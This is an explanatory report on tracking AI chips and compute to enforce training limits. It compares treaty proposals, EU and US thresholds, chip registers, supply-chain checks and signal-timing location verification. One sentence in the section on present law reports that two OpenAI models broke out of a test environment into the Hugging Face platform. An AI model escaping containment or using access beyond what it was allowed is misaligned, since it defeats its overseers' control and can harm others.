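# Monitoring AI computing hardware as a basis for enforceable limits on its use

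## Why limits on the use of AI chips depend on monitoring

Monitoring AI computing hardware means tracking how many chips companies and governments use to build and run AI systems, where those chips are, and what they compute. Much of the interest in monitoring comes from proposals to limit what people may do with these chips, such as a rule against training runs above 10^24 FLOP without approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists one that sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and three that set it at 10^25 or 10^27.

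Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is the later use of the finished model to produce text, images or code. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, and one arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and computing power in general is called compute. Developers of large models use AI chips, which are processors made for data centres and distinct from consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. In the number format common in training, an H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, 10,000 in three days, and 100 in nine and a half months.

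To enforce a limit on the compute used to train a model, a regulator has to know who holds enough chips to reach the limit in a plausible time, whether those chips were training a model or doing something else, how long they ran, and whether two runs that look separate add up to one. It cannot learn all this from the size of a data centre. It also needs the information early, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the owner can share copies online and thieves can steal them, after which anyone can run a copy on relatively little compute. A regulator that learns of a forbidden run a year later can punish the developer but may have no way to recall the model.

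### Denying chips and limiting their use

Governments already restrict AI chips, mostly by denying them to certain buyers. The United States did this in October 2022 and October 2023 with export controls on sales to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes these controls as defining the restricted chips by performance and also covering the machines that make chips. An official applying such a ban needs to know the type of chip and who is buying it. The ban applies regardless of what the buyer would have computed, so it blocks harmless work too.

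Denying access to chips also requires information. Ansari notes that export controls work only if someone can confirm who has the chips after the sale, catch diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent capacity in the cloud, and that the controls themselves provide none of this. But all of these tasks concern who has the chips or access to them, rather than how the chips are used.

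A limit on use applies to parties that are allowed to have the chips. An export ban does not affect a domestic company with 100,000 H100s in its own buildings, but the 10^24 rule is aimed at such a company. Its chips may answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. The ownership records would be identical in both weeks, but the activity inside the buildings would differ. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, observe that clusters used for inference need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. Collecting such signs would make a limit on use conceivable.

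The extra effort makes the restriction more precise. Under a limit on use, a company keeps its chips and most of its business, but must give up one activity or seek approval for it. A government that can only deny chips does not have this option.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement, categories that are also useful well beyond hardware. Monitoring detects what chips are doing, verification establishes that a claim about their use is true, and enforcement prevents or penalises breaches.

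Suppose a company is not approved to exceed 10^24 FLOP and declares a training run of 6 × 10^23. Billing records and power readings show that 2,000 of its H100s were busy for thirty days. At the pace assumed above, that is enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the declared figure. The company replies that the chips spent most of the month serving customers. So far, this is all monitoring. Finding out whether the reply is true is verification, and a fine or an order to stop would be enforcement.

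Without monitoring, the verifier has only the declaration to work from. It could confirm the declared figure of 6 × 10^23 and never learn that the other chip-hours existed. With monitoring but no verification, the regulator has only a suspicious power reading and a plausible excuse. According to Ansari, power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A regulator that fined companies on such readings would punish some innocent ones, and a court would probably reverse the fines. If it fined no one, companies could ignore the rule. Sastry and colleagues point out that penalties are possible only if the legal system knows that a violation occurred.

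Monitoring has some value even without limits or enforcement, since a government can use it to forecast which companies or countries will be able to build which AI systems. Enforcement depends on both monitoring and limits, because without them a government would have to guess when to act.

Verification also requires more care than ordinary inspection, because the operator's weights, data and code are valuable secrets, in some cases with military significance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, defines the task as attesting to claims about AI development and use without compromising a system's security or its owner's proprietary information. An inspector who read everything on the machines would expose that information, so much of the technical work on monitoring is an attempt to check whether a run complies while revealing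 little else about it.

### Why compute is the thing to control

A regulator could in principle control the data, the algorithms or the finished model instead of compute. Others had noticed the importance of compute earlier, but Sastry and colleagues made the full argument for choosing it. They scored compute, data, algorithms and the finished model on four properties: how easily an outsider can detect each one, keep it from someone and measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute scores high on all four. Data and algorithms never score above medium, and the finished model scores high only on concentration of supply.

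Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of chips in one place and enough power to run them. It is excludable because only one party can hold a given chip at a time, whereas an algorithm can be copied. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have known speeds. The supply chain is also very narrow, so a government that wanted to count new AI chips would have few factories to monitor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates about 90% of those chips.

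Quantifiability is the most questionable of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is true of capacity. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the hours in a month gives the maximum computation an operator could have done, but does not show what the operator did. This maximum establishes compliance only if it is below the limit. In the example above, it was well over the limit, and the company may still have complied.

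Compute may not remain a good proxy for danger. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed for any given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. One example, cited by Heim and colleagues, is AlphaFold 2, which beat humans at predicting the shapes of proteins after training on fewer than 10^23 operations. A comparable model with dangerous uses would fall well below a 10^24 limit. Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models at any moment will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving performance. That is a fair defence of rules aimed at the leading developers. It is a much weaker defence of rules meant to stop anyone from obtaining a particular ability, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling and the limit has to be lowered to match.

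Regulating deployment instead would avoid some of these problems. Sastry and colleagues expect such regulation to exist but think it insufficient for the worst risks, partly because copies of a model are hard to find once they spread and because a single use, such as designing a pathogen, can do harm far beyond where it happens. Training is the stage at which the activity is still large and concentrated enough to detect.

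### Three conditions for an enforceable limit

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, derive three conditions from the principle that a control regime must cover any set of chips large enough to break the agreement.

Every new AI chip has to go from the factory to a facility where someone can monitor its use. Otherwise a developer could obey the 10^24 rule in its declared data centre and break it with chips sent elsewhere.

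Inspectors must also find existing chips hidden outside the monitored pool. Owners would declare most existing chips when an agreement begins, and inspectors would search for any they leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for in public sources. If one in a thousand of those million were H100-class chips installed together, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run every month.

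Finally, monitored chips must not be used to break the rule. Enforcing this involves distinguishing training from inference, checking declarations, and having the power to halt a run.

The conditions support one another. If all new chips enter the pool, the search for hidden ones has to be completed only once, at the start of the agreement, because nothing adds to the hidden stock. If the search fails, even perfect monitoring of declared sites covers only the chips that owners chose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as limits become lower, because a smaller facility looks more like any other commercial building. They also find that the proposals they compared focus more on monitoring declared chips than on the other two conditions.

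Their analysis is deliberately narrow. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic policing, and does not cover what happens after someone detects a violation. It is still the clearest available breakdown of the problem. After a closer look at the limits themselves, the following sections discuss each of its conditions in turn.

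### What present law relies on

The two best-known compute thresholds in law are milder than the 10^24 rule. They attach duties to large training runs but forbid none, and both start from a compute figure that the developer supplies.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government before a training run above 10^26 operations, more than any model had used at the time, and to share the results of safety tests. It also placed duties on the owners of large computing clusters and on cloud providers. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025. According to Ansari, the order showed that governments can administer reporting based on compute, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a developer had a reason to mislead.

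Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft or misuse. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

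Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also demand technical documentation, which must cover the computing resources and energy used to develop the model. But the provider writes that documentation, and an evaluation of the finished model tests what it can do but does not count the operations used to train it. The unit responsible for evaluations is also small, with 36 people days before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

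The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. In March 2024 Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above it. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission, which must amend the threshold when technology requires, had not committed to an update. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In June the European Parliament approved amendments to the act, and its *AI Act* (2026) describes them as maintaining the law's main provisions.

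A new threshold would still rely on compute figures reported by developers. Ansari looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, where developers cooperate voluntarily, and found that none had an independent technical means of checking reported compute or discovering an unreported run. An episode from July 2026 suggests how much the authorities depend on companies for information. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

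By late November, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the same weeks, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and gave compute use as one of two examples.

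## The limits that have been proposed and what each requires a verifier to know

Treaty drafters go further than present law and propose to forbid some uses of AI chips. Their limits restrict six things: the size or speed of a cluster, the location or user of the chips, the type of work the chips do, the total FLOP of a training run, the FLOP added to an existing model, and the training method. A verifier has to establish a different fact for each, with evidence that ranges from a count of chips to the developer's source code.

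### From counting chips to reading code

Limits on cluster size require the least of the operator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require owners to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share links faster than 25 Gbit/s or work together over a network. A verifier needs to know the number, model and connections of the chips, but not what they compute. An inventory confirmed by a walk through the building would supply this information,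 but it would not reveal clusters that the owner left out.

Limits on location or user require the verifier to know where each chip is and who controls it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and that sales to countries outside the agreement be denied by default. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s track their hardware and check who their customers are. To verify location, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) timing how long a chip takes to return a signed reply. The obvious evidence of who uses the chips is the cloud provider's customer records. These reveal business relationships but not models. However, they show only who signed the contract, and the signatory may be a front company.

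To enforce a rule that allows inference but forbids training, a verifier has to know whether the chips are changing a model's weights. Scher and colleagues rely on this distinction in their draft because they want existing AI services to keep running. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more data traffic between chips than inference does, so they suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, which an inspector can examine without reading the data they carry. Their draft also lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and requires operators to switch chips off where no method gives enough assurance. Allowing inference assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model able to cause a catastrophe through inference alone, controls would have to cover inference too and would become more invasive.

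A cap on total training FLOP applies to a single model, which may have been trained over many months and at several sites. The verifier has to add up all the operations used to train it, unless the operator's chips could not have reached the limit even at full speed. A larger operator has to show what its chips were doing when they weren't training that model, which requires usage records and some way to check that the records are accurate.

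The parties also have to agree on how to count operations. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two counts, the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total in the number format used, so that a developer cannot lower the figure by changing format. They count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings as training whenever these update the weights. Aguirre would have a standards body write the counting rules, accept good-faith quarterly estimates at first, and eventually require a cryptographically attested total with each model output.

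Post-training is any training done on a model after its initial run. To enforce a limit on it, a verifier must also know which weights a run started from. Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model made before the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so nobody can stop people from running them, but an agreement might stop people from improving them much. A developer that has spent 5 × 10^23 FLOP is within the rules if it started from random weights, but at five times the limit if it started from an older model. The chip records would look the same in both cases, so the verifier needs other evidence about the starting weights. A cryptographic fingerprint would reveal less than the weights themselves, but someone would still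 have to confirm that the run started from those weights.

The most intrusive limit is on training methods. In the same draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which keeps developers from applying new algorithms discovered in breach of the agreement. Power readings and cable inspections do not show which algorithm a chip is running, so inspectors would read the training code and data. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve such a run on site. The draft forbids them to take away storage devices or data, but they could still remember what they read. This may be the hardest provision to get accepted, because a company would be showing its methods to a rival government.

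### Four proposals compared

Three other proposals put numbers on at least some of these limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt large training runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre proposes limits on training and running AI.

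| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | No fixed ban; 10^25 FLOP is an example of a first ceiling | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP, counting all compute behind an output |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | No figure | Licence, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly | No separate figure |
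| Duties below the ban | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Closer scrutiny above the ceiling | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Cluster size or rate | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 10^20 FLOP/s is an example | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s for a running AI system |

The two bans listed for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and its licensing rules match those in ControlAI's brief. The comparison misstates two other proposals. It lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, but that paper gives the figure as an example of a ceiling that would trigger more scrutiny. It also says Aguirre would require licences from 10^25 FLOP, but Aguirre asks only for reports at that level and ties licences to what a system can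 do.

The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the most permissive ones, mainly because the bans are meant to achieve different things. Scher and colleagues want theirs to prevent superintelligence with a wide margin, so they set it slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI explains that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI also assumes that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that by then the same amount of compute would produce more capable models.

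Aguirre treats the ban as a backstop. His limit of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025, and he doubts that any cap would stop dangerous human-level AI unless it were quite low. To prevent that, he relies on strict legal liability and on licences that depend on capability. *A Narrow Path* also proposes a licensing system below the threshold for its ban, and ControlAI's brief adds prohibitions on dangerous abilities that apply to models of any size.

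Aguirre's cap also differs in covering the total compute behind an output, including the training of every neural network that contributed to it. A system assembled from several models would therefore reach his cap sooner than it would reach an equal cap on single training runs.

Political judgement probably accounts for some of the gap. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, and their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would start regulation at 10^21. By 2025 the threshold for Miotti's proposed ban had risen a thousandfold, although better algorithms were a reason to lower it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other early proposals of 10^23 FLOP from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. These figures reflect how much risk, and how much disruption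 to the industry, their proponents would accept, rather than a known point at which danger begins.

### How cluster limits support training limits

At 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.4 × 10^21 a day, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in about seven days and 10^24 in about two years. Scher and colleagues get nearly the same times by assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed, and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the times would be 18 days and five years.

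A limit on cluster size therefore works by making forbidden runs slow. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to break the 10^24 ban. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it. The limit protects the 10^22 threshold much less, because the same owner could cross it in a week without asking for approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale with current algorithms have so far appeared harmless.

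The cluster limit does far less to prevent illegal improvements to published models than to prevent illegal new ones, even though published models may be the better starting point for someone with few chips. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach the post-training ban's threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 72 days, which is a practical length for a project.

The same division applies to the other proposals. Under *A Narrow Path*, a data centre just below the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which training requires a licence. The thresholds for its two bans give the same waiting time. At Aguirre's maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to 100,000 H100s, a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. His rate cap is instead meant to keep AI systems from operating too fast for people to control.

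All these times assume that an owner uses only one cluster. Scher and colleagues would count chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, wherever they are, and forbid owners to split clusters to escape monitoring. That closes the legal loophole, but a verifier would still have to discover that several small sites were working together.

### How well FLOP tracks danger

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate by Ho and colleagues that Scher and colleagues use. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. At the threefold rate, the thousandfold gap between the highest and lowest proposed bans equals a little over six years of progress. After that time, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24, and a ban at 10^27 would allow far more capable models.

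The waiting times shrink as well. After one year of threefold progress, 16 H100s could train a model matching a present-day 10^24 FLOP model in eight months, and after two years, in under three months. To keep the wait at two years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to five after the first year and to fewer than two after the second. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

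Developers can also build on compute that others have already used. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger one's ability with much less compute. A limit that counts only the small model's own run would miss most of the compute that produced it. Aguirre's rule would add the larger model's training to the count. That seems right in principle, but the verifier would then have to know where the training data came from, which the chips' activity does not show. Inspectors might recognise such data if they could read it, as Scher and colleagues propose for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but that proposal would not cover smaller runs.

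Fine-tuning presents a similar difficulty. A separate limit on post-training only partly addresses it, because a modest amount of well-chosen training can add a great deal of ability. Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights accordingly. Producing the attempts is computationally a form of inference, and it can take up much of the total compute. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training but do not specify whether these attempts count. Two honest operators could therefore report very different figures for the same run.

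The last difficulty is that a finished model often does better, without extra training, if it has more compute to reason at length or to try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustrative example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with more compute at inference. If these numbers were right, a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would stop the first model and allow the second.

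Ansari builds on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. A broad enough counting rule could, in theory, cover the first three, but it cannot cover inference unless the limit applies to more than training. According to Ansari, the EU's threshold, the revoked American one, and the UK's voluntary code place no duty on inference.

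Substituting inference for training takes extra compute for every answer, however, so a company serving millions of people this way would need a great many chips, which a verifier could count. A group that wants the answer to one dangerous question needs the extra compute only once, so a training limit offers little protection against such a group when a suitable model is already available.

### Moving or replacing the threshold

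Most defenders of FLOP limits accept these weaknesses and propose to keep adjusting the threshold. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, governments would meet at least once a year to review it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the threshold would be three times too high by the time of a review one year later. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

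These procedures settle who may change the threshold, but not what the new threshold should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking a broad set of ability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This would tie the limit to evidence, but the adjustment would come only after someone had trained the more efficient model. They also acknowledge that the tests are imprecise enough to require a substantial safety margin.

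Scher and colleagues also propose slowing the fall by banning research that would make training more efficient. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, and they would verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Chip monitoring would help little here, because researchers can come up with more efficient methods without using a data centre.

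A limit could instead apply directly to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. Capability limits are more useful for deciding what may be done with a finished model, as in Aguirre's licensing tiers. Ansari expects that hardware controls tied to training compute will eventually need capability tests alongside them, however often regulators adjust the threshold. To run these tests, a verifier needs access to the model itself, which is more sensitive than any record of chip use.

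Another defence is that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth examining. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and needs a mechanism for updates. This is a good defence of the EU's 10^25 threshold, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The defence is weaker for a ban, which has no later step to correct a threshold set so low that it forbids useful models or so high that it may permit a catastrophe.

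Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating developers instead of models, with a trigger such as a developer's annual spending on AI research or compute. A company that moved its spending from training to inference would remain covered, and auditors could check the figure from its accounts. But the trigger would only identify whom to regulate, not limit any particular run, and a small group working with a published model would probably fall below it.

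Lowering the threshold is still the main option for anyone who wants an outright ban, but it makes monitoring much more expensive. A developer needs about 32,000 H100s running at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, but only 32, costing about $1 million in 2025 prices, to reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold does not weaken the monitoring of chips in declared facilities, since inspectors check each chip anyway, but that costs rise with the number of parties able to break the rule. Faster chips have a similar effect because they fit the same amount of compute into a smaller site.

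If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years, an amount of computation that four H100s could perform in a year. Scher and colleagues expect that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

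## Accounting for chips: production records, location checks and undeclared sites

A threshold binds only the owners of chips that the verifier knows about, however low governments set it. The verifier can record new chips from the factory onwards and periodically check that the records are still accurate. Inspectors need other ways to find chips that appear in no record.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

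A chip factory prints dozens of identical circuits, called dies, on each silicon wafer, tests them and rejects the defective ones. A packaging plant mounts each good die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which cloud companies and other buyers install in data centres. Some years later, the owners resell or scrap the servers.

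A register would give each chip an identity at the start and add an entry whenever the chip changed location or owner. A printed serial number would be a weak identity because anyone can copy it onto another chip. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is harder to copy, and the chip can use it to sign messages to prove which chip sent them. Even so, most entries would depend on what people chose to report.

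| Step | What the register would record | Who could falsify it | What could expose the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and testing | Wafers started, good dies, defective dies | The factory, by reporting good dies as defective | Inspectors who count the rejects |
| Packaging | Identity of each finished chip, memory stacks used | The packaging plant, by leaving out a batch | Delivery records of the memory makers |
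| Sale and export | Buyer, final user, destination | A distributor or a front company | Customs and payment records |
| Installation | Building, server, operator | The operator, by moving chips after an inspection | Repeat visits and location checks |
| Resale and repair | New owner, replacement chips | Either party, by not reporting the sale | A chip that stops answering location checks |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | The owner, by reporting a working chip as destroyed | A witness at the destruction |

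The early steps are the easiest to check because so few companies carry them out. Besides TSMC's dominance in fabrication and ASML's in lithography machines, Koopmanschap and Barten point to two bottlenecks. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory.

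Because these companies supply one another, an inspector can compare their books. An H100 uses five memory stacks. Suppose the memory makers report delivering five million stacks for H100s, and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips. The missing 500,000 stacks are enough for another 100,000 chips, and the plant would have to explain where they went. The comparison can't be exact, because some stacks fail during assembly. If a plant usually spoiled 2% of its stacks, it could hide enough stacks for 20,000 chips in every million by reporting them as waste, unless inspectors also counted the rejects.

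Tracking lithography machines also helps. A factory cannot print the most advanced chips without them, so an inspector who knows where every machine is also knows which factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that halts production at any factory whose output nobody can track, and by default refuses transfers of chips or chipmaking machines to places outside the regime. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and probably for some years. If the threshold fell far enough, a secret factory would become feasible, because it could be smaller and simpler. Theft in transit would also become easier as the number of chips needed for a violation fell, but they do not expect it to defeat tracking at any particular cluster size.

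By their count, seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would send inspectors into the chip factories. The other five would rely on the factories' own reports for the first entries in the register.

### Chips that a new register would miss

A register that began today would start with a large backlog. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which is how they reach their estimate of about a million unaccounted-for chips.

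That figure is a judgement and could be much too high or too low. A million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take 29 days to finish a 10^27 FLOP run, the size at which bans would begin under the most permissive proposals. A single owner is unlikely to hold them all, but a tenth of them could finish the run within ten months.

Inspectors can trace a chip to its owner without learning where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house roughly three million of the 20.2 million chips, or about 15%, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. For the rest, inspectors could compare owners' declarations with sales records.

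Smuggling can add to the hidden stock after the register begins. A US federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In a scheme like the one alleged, the register's entry for the sale can be accurate, because the buyer exists and moves the chips only later. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its true location. GeoComply sells location checks and has an interest in that conclusion, but a register probably could not catch such a scheme without some check after delivery.

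Chips made in China may never pass through an American seller or a Taiwanese factory. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. For now, the gap limits how much unrecorded compute Chinese factories can add, but a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Under a rule that halted production at untracked factories, China would in practice have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips. If China stayed outside an agreement, the register would at best cover foreign chips sold there, and other governments would have to estimate China's own production from intelligence.

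### Timing a chip's reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) examines ways to check a chip's location without visiting it. The main method relies on signal delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused.

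No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark:

distance = speed × time / 2

Light travels 300,000 km in a second, or 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light travels about two thirds as fast, so the maximum falls to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

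Replies also spend time in routers and in the chip, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it look closer while the key stays inside the chip. The method therefore depends on the hardware that protects the key, because if someone extracted it, another device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

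Whether such a check is precise enough depends on distance. A landmark in Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out a move to Hainan or the mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a move to China, and ordinary network delays alone could easily take that long. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but it does not remove the delays.

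A timed reply does not identify the building the chip is in or the person using it, who may be renting it from another country. The reply would also be the same whether the chip were training a forbidden model, serving customers or sitting idle. Location checks can keep the register accurate, but enforcing a limit on use also requires evidence about training, which neither the checks nor the register provides.

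A missing reply is also ambiguous. Someone may have smuggled the chip into a building without internet access, but a network card may also have failed, or the owner may have put the server in storage. Some secure facilities keep their machines offline on purpose. Any rule that relies on timed replies must specify how long an owner has to explain a missing one and what evidence will be accepted instead.

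### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the Chip Security Act. The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

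The June text would require exporters to secure each covered chip with a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The commerce secretary could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States or from another body the secretary considers reliable
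- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

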